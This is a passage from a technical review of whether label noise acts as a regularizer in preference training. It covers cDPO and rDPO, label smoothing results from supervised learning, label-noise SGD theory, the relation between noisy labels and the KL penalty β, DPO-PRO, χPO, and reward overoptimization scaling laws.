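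R-DPO, from Park and colleagues (2024), is a different method that penalizes length. Sun and colleagues list it separately from rDPO. The paper on PLC-DPO, another variant of DPO, cites Park and colleagues for a baseline it calls rDPO, so the baseline's numbers may describe the effect of length regularization rather than anything about label noise.

Huang and colleagues use the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ in two different senses. In their theory, $\alpha = 0$ means no smoothing. Their experiments list values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which make sense only as the target for the labelled preference, so there 1.0 means no smoothing.

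When it is unclear whether a loss is cDPO or rDPO, the sign in front of $\varepsilon$ is usually enough to tell. cDPO adds the $\varepsilon$-weighted term, while rDPO subtracts it and divides the result by $1-2\varepsilon$. Training logs can also help, because the cDPO loss is always positive, while the rDPO loss drops below zero on pairs with large margins. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of 5, the cDPO loss is 0.51 and the rDPO loss is −0.62.

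## Label noise as a regularizer in supervised learning

The idea that corrupted data can improve a model comes from ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns to predict a category or number from labelled examples. Several results there are solid, but they depend on conditions that preference training often does not meet.

### Noise on inputs and noise on labels

The classic result concerns inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analyzed a network that receives each training input with a small random disturbance, drawn afresh every time. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output, $t$ the target, and $\xi$ a disturbance with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Expanding $f$ around $x$ and averaging the squared error over $\xi$ gives

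$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (f-t)^2 + \tau^2\big[f'(x)^2 + (f-t)\,f''(x)\big]$$

Near the optimum, $f$ equals the average target, so the term with $f''$ averages to zero, leaving a penalty on $f'(x)^2$. This is a form of Tikhonov regularization, which favors functions that change slowly with the input.

Now leave the input alone and add noise $\delta$ with mean zero to the target:

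$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-t-\delta)^2\big] = (f-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

The extra term doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't act as a penalty. Bishop notes that a sufficiently flexible network averages over noise in the targets and learns the underlying trend. Flipping category labels also moves the average target towards an even split, but it still doesn't penalize rapid changes in the network's output. If label noise helps, it must do so through the shifted target or through the randomness of individual updates, which an averaged loss leaves out.

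### Deliberately wrong labels

*DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested deliberate label errors on image classifiers. Each time an image came up in training, the algorithm replaced its label with one drawn at random from all the classes, with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and ten classes, 18% of labels were wrong at any moment, but a given image had its correct label on most passes. The table shows test error (in %) for a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR). Dropout, the standard alternative, switches off random units during training.

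| Dataset | No regularization | DisturbLabel | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| SVHN | 3.93 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.50 | 20.26 | 19.42 | 19.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.72 | 51.83 | 49.08 | 48.72 |

Xie and colleagues found that wrong labels reduced error with the network and data held fixed, which is evidence that corruption itself can help. But most of the benefit disappears when the baseline already uses dropout. On CIFAR-10, wrong labels cut the error by 2.2 points without dropout and by 0.2 points with it, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. When combining the two methods, Xie and colleagues halved the noise rate to avoid regularizing the network too strongly.

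DisturbLabel helped most when training data were scarce. When trained on 600 MNIST images instead of 60,000, the unregularized network fitted its training set perfectly but misclassified 10.92% of the test set. DisturbLabel reduced the test error to 6.38%.

Xie and colleagues also trained with soft labels that produce the same average gradient as the random replacements. Accuracy hardly changed from ordinary training, so the benefit of random replacement in these experiments came from the randomness rather than the shifted target. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) also reports a difference between label noise and smoothing. On MNIST, both made the network's internal representations sparser, meaning that fewer units were active, but noise had the stronger effect.

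### Softened targets

Other experiments did find gains from soft labels. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) as the average effect of replacing each label, with probability $\alpha$, by one drawn uniformly from the $K$ classes. The labelled class gets a target of $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. For two classes, this is the smoothing used in cDPO with $\varepsilon = \alpha/2$. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, label smoothing lowered the error from 23.1% to 22.8%.

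*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that label smoothing had little effect on accuracy in its image experiments: 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it on CIFAR-10, 72.1% and 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and 80.9% both ways on ImageNet. Smoothing clearly improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average gap between the two from 0.150 to 0.024. Temperature scaling alone, which divides all of a trained model's scores by one constant, reduced the gap to 0.021. A developer who wants only calibrated probabilities can therefore get them after training, without changing the labels.

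Their results on English-to-German translation bear more directly on generated text. Smoothing raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 25.3 to 25.8, but it also raised perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92, meaning the smoothed model predicted the reference text less well. Müller and colleagues tried to reproduce the BLEU gain by rescaling the unsmoothed model's confidence and recovered only part of it. These results are a precedent for better output from a model that does worse on a predictive measure, but they offer little evidence about the cause in preference training, because translation models smooth the target for every next token over a whole vocabulary, while cDPO smooths a single choice between two complete responses.

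Smoothing also hurts distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher network's probabilities. On MNIST, a teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained with dropout (0.59% versus 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate (0.91% versus 0.74%). Müller and colleagues attribute the student's higher error rate to lost information about which wrong classes resemble the right one.

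### Smoothing labels that are already wrong

Label smoothing can improve accuracy when training labels are noisy, even though it acts like extra noise on average. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) replaced 20% of training labels with randomly chosen ones, kept those errors fixed, and measured accuracy on clean test images. On CIFAR-100, over five runs, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ raised accuracy from 57.1% to 60.7%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 points.

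Smoothing reduced memorization of the wrong labels in the training set. Without it, the network predicted the planted wrong label for 17.9% of the mislabelled training images and the true label for 39.9%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, these shares were 8.3% and 53.0%. For a linear model with centered data and squared loss, Lukasik and colleagues show that smoothing multiplies the weights by $1-\alpha$, which shrinks them much as an ordinary penalty on large weights would. In a two-dimensional example with 5% of one class mislabelled, both smoothing and such a penalty moved the decision boundary back to its correct place.

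These experiments compare two losses on the same noisy labels, so they support softening labels but don't show that corrupting them helps. Smoothing also wasn't always the best remedy. On ImageNet with 20% noise, accuracy was 70.9% without smoothing and at most 71.6% with it. Forward correction, which fits the noisy labels using an explicit model of the noise, reached 73.4%.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, asked how much smoothing remains useful as the noise grows. For two classes, their answer follows from counting how much each source of softness shrinks the labels. Random flips at rate $e$ multiply the distance of the average label from an even split by $1-2e$, and smoothing at rate $r$ multiplies it by $1-r$. If $r^*$ is the best smoothing rate for clean labels, the two together should shrink it by $1-r^*$:

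$$(1-2e)(1-r) = 1-r^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{r^*-2e}{1-2e}$$

When $e$ exceeds $r^*/2$, the best smoothing rate is negative. Negative smoothing sets the target above 1 for the labelled class and below 0 for the other, which encourages confident predictions. Setting $r^* = 0$ gives $r = -2e/(1-2e)$, which is the correction that rDPO applies to preference pairs.

The experiments agree with the direction of this formula better than with its sizes. These are test accuracies (in %) on Splice, a small benchmark dataset, and on CIFAR-10 at different noise rates:

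| Smoothing rate $r$ | Splice, no noise | Splice, 40% | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.0 | 76.0 | 88.9 | 73.2 |
| 0 | 97.6 | 80.6 | 85.1 | 75.3 |
| −4 | 94.6 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 77.2 |

On Splice, the best smoothing rate without noise was 0.8, so the formula predicts a best rate of zero at 40% noise. The best rate tried at that noise level was −8, which gave 84.5% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, strong positive and strong negative smoothing both beat no smoothing by nearly four points, which a formula with one optimum does not predict. The CIFAR figures take the better of two training procedures, because training with negative smoothing often got stuck unless the network had first trained normally.

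Memorization probably explains the difference from Lukasik and colleagues' results. The formula describes average labels, as if data were unlimited. Their CIFAR networks were trained on each image about 164 times, often enough to learn individual label errors, and smoothing limited the damage. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) also derives a best smoothing level for noisy labels, but leaves open whether smoothing helps at all when the labels are clean.

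### Why fresh noise favors flat solutions

The most developed theory of how label noise can help is based on the randomness it adds to updates. A network with more parameters than examples can usually fit every example exactly in many ways, and these solutions form a continuous set. Plain gradient descent stops when it reaches this set, because the gradient there is zero. If the labels keep receiving fresh noise, the parameters drift along the set towards flatter solutions, where small parameter changes affect the loss less.

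A model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and output $uv$ illustrates the mechanism. It is trained on a single example with target 1, so the loss is $\frac12(uv-1)^2$. Every point with $uv = 1$ fits the example perfectly. If sharpness is measured as the sum of the loss's second derivatives in $u$ and $v$, it equals $u^2+v^2$ at these points. It is 16.06 at $(4,\ 0.25)$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $(1,1)$.

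At each step, replace the target by 2 or 0 at random, so that it is still 1 on average. Write $r$ for the output minus the noisy target and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The update is

$$u \leftarrow u-\eta r v, \qquad v \leftarrow v-\eta r u$$

Let $D = u^2-v^2$ measure how unbalanced the two parameters are. Substituting the update, the terms in $\eta r$ cancel and leave

$$D_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta^2r^2)\,D$$

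With $\eta = 0.01$, a target of 2 moves the model from $(4,\ 0.25)$ to $(4.0025,\ 0.29)$, and a target of 0 moves it to $(3.9975,\ 0.21)$. The changes in $uv$ have opposite signs and roughly cancel over time. But $D$ falls from 15.9375 to 15.9359 in both cases, because $r^2$ is positive for either target. After a little under 7,000 steps, $D$ has halved and the sharpness is about 8. The drift continues towards a balanced solution.

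If the wrong target of 2 is instead permanent, the model reaches $uv = 2$ within a few dozen steps, $r$ goes to zero, and $D$ stops changing after shrinking by about 0.03%. A fixed error changes what the model learns, but it causes no further drift once the model has fit it.

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result for squared loss and stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example or a small batch at a time. With label noise, the stable solutions with zero training error locally minimize the average squared gradient of the model's output with respect to its parameters. In one experiment, a model had to recover a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. Training error went to zero with or without label noise, but test error went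 to zero only with label noise, and much later than training error did.

Their proof covered only small movements around a solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to longer paths. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and batches of $B$ examples, they show that training behaves as if it minimized

$$L + \lambda R, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R \approx \tfrac14\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2L$$

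Here $L$ is the loss without added noise and $\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2L$ is its sharpness. A larger learning rate strengthens the effect, and a larger batch weakens it.

Flatness is useful only if flat solutions generalize better, and this has been proved only for special models. In one of them, only $\kappa$ of $d$ inputs affect the answer, and the model represents each weight as a difference of squares. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen et al., 2020) proved that label noise finds the correct sparse solution in a model of this type. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) reduced the number of examples required to the order of $\kappa\ln d$. Gradient descent without label noise, started from large weights, needs on the order of $d$. With $\kappa = 5$ and $d = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, that is 46 examples against 10,000. This advantage depends on the true answer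 being as simple as the flattest solution.

### Do preference runs meet the conditions?

The theory's conditions match ordinary preference training poorly:

| Condition in the theory | Usual preference training |
|---|---|
| Each step draws new label noise | The dataset keeps the same flips and annotator errors throughout |
| Training continues for about $1/\eta^2$ steps | Training ends after one to three epochs |
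| The model fits every clean label exactly | Many margins are still moving when training ends |
| The optimizer is SGD | The optimizer is usually Adam |
| Gradients change substantially as parameters move | Small updates leave gradients nearly constant |

Redrawn label flips could produce the same kind of drift in DPO, towards models whose margins are less sensitive to their parameters, even though DPO uses a logistic loss. Suppose each pair's label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$ every time the pair appears, and the model reaches the optimal margin $m$, where $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, on every pair. The second derivative of the averaged loss with respect to the margin is then $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m)) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is also the variance that flips add to the gradient coefficient. The noise covariance therefore equals the matrix of second derivatives, which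 meets the requirement in Li and colleagues' analysis that the two be proportional.

It is hard to get both fresh noise and a fitted model in the same run. A single epoch ends before the model has fitted the data, and over many epochs the model fits the fixed flips too, so the noise fades, as in the example with a permanent target of 2. A preference dataset that keeps the votes of several disagreeing raters on the same pair is an exception. Blanc and colleagues point out that redrawing noise is equivalent to keeping two copies of each example with contradictory labels, and such a dataset already contains contradictory labels without any added flips.

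The drift may also be too slow to affect alignment training. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves, for its setting, that the loss falls exponentially fast before the drift matters. The drift takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, which is a trillion at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while the DPO runs of Chowdhury and colleagues lasted 1,000. This comparison is rough because Adam rescales its updates, and Li and colleagues leave Adam to future work.

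Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a frozen model, is a less clear case. The add-on is a product of two trainable matrices, so it resembles $uv$ and could in principle drift. But if the parameters barely move, the model behaves almost like a linear one, whose sharpness is the same at every solution. Blanc and colleagues note that the effect they describe cannot occur with only one trainable layer.

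### Smoothing in language-model fine-tuning

Recent work has applied label smoothing to language models, mainly to correct overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example responses, worsened calibration in every language examined, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. It proposes smoothing as a remedy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that smoothing helps models keep their calibration during instruction tuning, but appears ineffective for models with large vocabularies and small hidden layers. These models have difficulty becoming overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

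These papers smooth the next-token targets. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) writes smoothing as an added penalty on the divergence between the model's predictions and a uniform distribution over all classes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a smoothing rate of 0.1, every token gets a target probability of at least one in a million, even if it would make no sense in context. In cDPO, by contrast, smoothing acts only on the margin between two given responses. A calibration gain from token smoothing is therefore not evidence that softer preference labels improve the generated text.

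### What carries over to preference pairs

The arithmetic of Wei and colleagues carries over most directly to preference labels, which have two classes. If the best smoothing for error-free preferences were $\varepsilon = 0.05$ (so $r^* = 0.1$) and 11% of the labels were random errors, the best $r$ would be $-0.15$. The existing errors would already soften the targets too much, and added flips would worsen this. Human errors cluster in close calls, so the exact number means little, but anyone who proposes to corrupt human labels further has to explain why the existing errors don't already provide enough regularization.

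The protection against memorization that Lukasik and colleagues found should carry over to reward models or DPO runs that make many passes over a small, noisy dataset. The gain should be smaller in runs of one to three epochs, where there is less memorization to prevent. Smoothing may also improve the calibration of a reward model's predicted preferences, although temperature scaling could do this without changing how the model ranks responses. The harm to distillation has no direct counterpart here, because a choice between two responses has only one wrong answer, so there are no similarities among wrong answers for smoothing to erase.

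DisturbLabel is the closest supervised analogue to the claim that corruption itself helps, but it had favorable conditions that are unusual for preference data. The original labels were correct, the method redrew the replacements on every pass, and training made 100 passes over the MNIST images. Its gains over dropout were small, so the unflipped runs in a preference experiment need careful tuning. The flat-solution theory may explain how label noise could help, but it predicts a benefit only if the flips are redrawn during training and training continues long after the model has fitted the data.

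## Whether noisy labels amount to a stronger KL penalty

Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, keeps a model close to its reference model without corrupting any labels. If flipped labels only have the same effect, a developer gains nothing by using them.

### Converting a flip rate into β

The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

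Reward and β enter only through their ratio. Random flips at rate ε shrink small margins to about $1-2\varepsilon$ of their size, and

$$e^{(1-2\varepsilon)\,r/\beta} = e^{\,r/\beta'}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

While margins are small, flipping 10% of labels therefore acts like multiplying β by 1.25. The factor is 1.67 at 20% and 5 at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information, so β′ is infinite and training does not change the model.

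A larger β can help only if the original β was too small. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The optimal policy then raises the average reward by $s^2/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Multiplying all rewards by 0.6 cuts the gain to 60% and the divergence to 36%. If the learned reward is accurate, the model improves less. Shrinking the rewards can help only if the learned reward is inaccurate far from the reference model.

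### Where the conversion fails

Flipped labels shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, so no single value of the KL coefficient β reproduces their effect. When 20% of labels are flipped, a true margin of 1 shrinks as if β had grown by a factor of 1.76. The factor is 2.03 for a margin of 2 and 3.67 for a margin of 5.

After flipping, the labels also no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses have rewards 0, 2 and 4, flipping 20% of the labels makes them imply a reward margin of 0.99 between neighbors and 1.32 between the outer two. No set of rewards fits this, because the outer margin has to equal the sum of the two margins between neighbors. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives margins of 0.79 between neighbors and 1.58 between the outer two. The best fit changes with these frequencies, so the choice of pairs to compare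 affects the policy, which it would not do with unlimited clean labels.

With limited data, flipped labels also cause ranking errors, which a larger β never does. Suppose nine people compare two responses whose true margin is 1. The majority picks the worse response 6.5% of the time with clean labels and 19% when 20% of the labels are flipped.

Noisy labels and a stronger KL penalty also affect the course of training differently. At the start of a DPO run, the gradient on a pair's log-probability ratio is proportional to β, so a larger β makes the first steps bigger, even though it keeps the final policy closer to the reference model. Flipped labels make the average first step smaller, as a lower learning rate would.

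Some training setups remove the shrinkage. Rescaling the learned rewards to a fixed standard deviation before reinforcement learning cancels a constant factor of 0.6. Adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe as common in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, has the same effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have the policy maximize the learned reward with a KL divergence of at most $K$, so halving every reward leaves the solution unchanged. In such setups, flipped labels can affect the policy only by changing the order and relative sizes of the rewards.

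### Best-of-n as a control

In best-of-n selection, the reference model generates $n$ responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the scores matters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue more generally that a reward model used to pick good responses needs to be right only up to an order-preserving transformation. They evaluated their reward models by best-of-n partly because it has no settings to tune, and used $n = 500$ and six levels of annotation noise.

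Comparing best-of-n with KL-regularized training can separate shrinkage from changed rankings. The comparison needs one reward model trained on flipped labels and another trained on the original ones, each used in both methods. If the flips help only in KL-regularized training, compressed rewards are the likely cause, and a larger β should help as much. If they also help in best-of-n, the flips must have improved the ranking, perhaps by keeping the reward model from memorizing individual pairs. Best-of-n applies the same amount of optimization with either reward model, because the usual formula for its divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, depends only on $n$ (it gives 5.2 for $n = 500$). However, best-of-n tests only responses that the reference model would plausibly write, and reinforcement learning can move beyond those.

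Aouad and colleagues ran most of this experiment for another purpose. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards and noiseless labels for up to 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and, separately, on noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. They then optimized against these smaller models using best-of-n and an idealized form of KL-regularized training. With both methods and both kinds of labels, the best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before this pattern emerges cleanly. Needing more comparisons reflects a loss of information, which a stronger KL penalty would not cause.

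Their theory also recommends a KL budget that grows with $\log M$. At small margins, a comparison with a 20% chance of a flipped label provides about 36% as much information as a clean one, so a rough extension of the theory lowers the best budget by about 1. So noisy labels do justify a somewhat stronger KL penalty, but only because the noise makes the learned reward less reliable.

### Sweeping β on clean labels

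The other control is to train on the unflipped labels with many combinations of β, learning rate and training length. The grid should include $\beta/(1-2\varepsilon)$, the value that label flipping approximates. If some combination matches the flipped run's win rate, the flips provided ordinary regularization that was available without wrong labels.

How much depends on these settings is clear from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, who trained a one-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. These are its win rates (in %, with standard errors over three runs) against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o:

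| β | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

Every cell uses the same labels. If flipping labels in the four-epoch run at β = 0.05 raised the win rate from 38% to 50%, the result would be striking, but stopping after one epoch would have given a higher win rate.

The learning rate needs to be varied along with β. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), which trains models to reason from a teacher's correct and incorrect solutions, reports that a higher β makes DPO more stable and often allows a higher learning rate, but may lower the best performance the model reaches even when the learning rate is tuned. A β sweep at one learning rate could therefore miss the best run on clean labels.

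### When researchers raised β on noisy labels

If the harm from noisy labels came from too little regularization, a larger β should reduce it. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested this in the experiments where win rates fell as flips increased, using T5-Large (770 million parameters) with default settings of β = 0.5 and a dropout rate of 0.1. A larger β generally failed to offset the noise and sometimes lowered the win rate further, as with random flips on the summarization task. More dropout did significant harm.

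The conversion suggests one reason, which is that with 40% of labels flipped, β = 0.5 already acts like 2.5 on small margins, so a higher β adds to a restraint that is probably too strong. A higher β also cannot repair rankings. A more informative test would lower β to $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta$ on the flipped labels. If shrinkage were the only damage, the win rate should recover.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) later reported a result that conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding. A model judged its own answers to create the preference pairs, and many of these judgments were probably close to arbitrary. After DPO training at the standard β of 0.1, the model solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt. The best configuration in the sweep, with β = 5, reached 13.56%. Supervised fine-tuning, which does not use rejected answers, still did better. A fiftyfold increase in β corresponds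 to a flip rate of 49%, so any restraint the noise supplied fell far short of what this model needed. Different starting values of β may explain much of the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues' default was five times higher. The KL penalty did not make noisy preference labels a good source of training data in either study.

Removing doubtful pairs worked better in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When the noise was concentrated in close comparisons, keeping only pairs whose winner had an estimated probability of being preferred above 0.8 improved win rates at every noise rate, although it discarded more than half of the data. They computed these probabilities from the true reward, which a developer does not have.

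### Penalizing confidence where people disagree

DPO-PRO, a method from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, also treats doubtful pairs differently, but keeps them in the data. It needs an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer the first response. Rather than trust $q$, it trains on the share $p$ that most contradicts the model's current margin, within the limit

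$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

where the developer chooses ρ. Kim and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to DPO with an added penalty. Because $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, the penalty is $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$, except where $p$ would otherwise leave the range from 0 to 1. Uniform smoothing charges the same price ε for margin on every pair. DPO-PRO charges most when opinion is evenly split and nothing when it is unanimous.

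The difference shows in the margins at which training would settle with unlimited data:

| Share preferring the first response | DPO trained on the shares | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 3.14 |

At this setting, DPO-PRO learns no preference from pairs with a share between 35% and 65%. It preserves more of the margin in clear cases than smoothing does. *SP^2DPO* (2026) has a similar aim and sets β for each pair according to how reliable its preference signal is.

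However, most datasets have only one binary label per pair, so $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, but this makes the penalty weight the same for every pair again.

The DPO-PRO experiments give mixed support. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the data. With no added noise, DPO won 43.8% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won between 40.3% and 43.2%, depending on ρ. At a noise level of 0.3, DPO was still ahead, with 36.2% against at most 35.2%. DPO-PRO led only at 0.6, with up to 29.0% against 27.0%. Most labels are reversed at that level, so a method can win by learning less from them. The results were more favorable to DPO-PRO when a reward model was the judge, and it then led on clean data too.

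A second task produced what looks like a benefit from noise. Llama 3 8B had to write reward functions for a program that allocates phone calls to mothers in a public health service. These are the win rates (in %); DrDPO is an earlier method that guards against worst-case changes to the whole dataset:

| Noise level | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

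DPO-PRO gained 28.6 points when the noise was added, and its 63.9% with noise exceeds the 55.0% that DPO reached on clean data. But DPO-PRO takes the share $q$ as input, and the noise moved every share towards one half, so for DPO-PRO the noise acted as label smoothing rather than as wrong labels. Less extreme shares also increase its penalty, so stronger regularization could explain the gain. Sweeping the learning rate and β on clean labels would test this, but Kim and colleagues kept the values they used on UltraFeedback. The results table also gives only one figure per condition, with no measure of variation between runs.

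### How good a safeguard is the KL penalty?

Even if noisy labels worked exactly like a larger β, they would share the weaknesses of the KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains a model too little on responses the data don't cover. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as it is under the reference model.

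A small version of their example has four responses:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 |

If neither B nor C appears in the preference data, the data cannot show that the learned reward has swapped them. With β = 0.1, the policy gives C a probability of 94%, and the average true reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. The best β, near 0.6, raises the average to only about 0.34, although always answering A would give 0.5. Flipping labels would not help, because the error concerns responses that nobody compared.

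Their alternative, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. This adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which rises much faster than the KL penalty when a response becomes far more probable than under the reference model. The largest increase is then on the order of $1 + 1/\beta$, or 11 in the example above. On the Reddit task with β = 0.005 and four epochs, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons and DPO won 0.5%.

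At β = 0.05 and one epoch, however, the two scored 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within the error. A well-tuned KL penalty may therefore be adequate, and χPO's main advantage is that it tolerates bad settings. χPO still requires choosing β, and the best value depends on quantities that nobody can observe. The theory is also less one-sided than the title suggests, since *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) cites work proving sharp guarantees for KL-regularized objectives. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses on which the policies agree.

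Kwa and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the tail of the reward error. Suppose one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand raises its average learned reward by at least 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.013, and need not be any more useful. If the probability of an error above $t$ falls like $t^{-3}$, as in this example, the policy can use larger errors to get the same gain, and the divergence approaches zero as the errors grow. If the probability falls like $e^{-t}$, the same strategy produces a divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any such heavy-tailed reward, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at almost no divergence, so multiplying β by 1.67 offers little protection.

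The same paper contains the main replies. The two open reward models it examines appear to have light tails. The highest-scoring text an automated search found for one of them was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise reward by less than 0.03. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the KL penalty works. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality, because other researchers have observed overoptimization in practice.

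Bounded rewards also prevent this failure, which may give label flips an advantage over a larger β. Raising β is equivalent to dividing the reward by a constant, which leaves a heavy-tailed reward heavy-tailed. Flipping 10% of labels limits the reward margin between two directly compared texts to about 2.2, but this limit doesn't extend to texts outside the data, where extreme errors are most likely. Clipping bounds the reward for every text without needing wrong labels, though Kwa and colleagues warn that it distorts the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

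## Label noise and reward overoptimization

Overoptimization is the strongest argument for treating label noise as regularization, because a model optimized too far against a learned reward gets worse. Anything that stops the optimization earlier could then help, and noisy labels might do that. But the reward is learned from the same labels, so noise also changes what the model is optimized for.

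### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline without collecting new human judgments. They used the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as a "gold" model, treating its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

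Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one. The gold reward $R$, counted from the initial model's average, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how much quality the first steps gain, and $b$ sets how fast the gain fades. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000. It peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the reward is $a^2/4b$. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so the same coefficients mean very different things in the two formulas. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

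The labels in this experiment contained no errors, since the response with the higher gold score always won. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require label noise. A small reward model and a limited number of comparisons are enough to produce it, and it decreased with larger reward models and with more data. This suggests that flipping labels should have an effect similar to shrinking the dataset, since flips reduce the information in each label.

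DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss), each with seven values of β, and measured win rates, as judged by GPT-4, in place of the gold reward. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in $d$ did about as well as the formula, so the logarithm is not essential.

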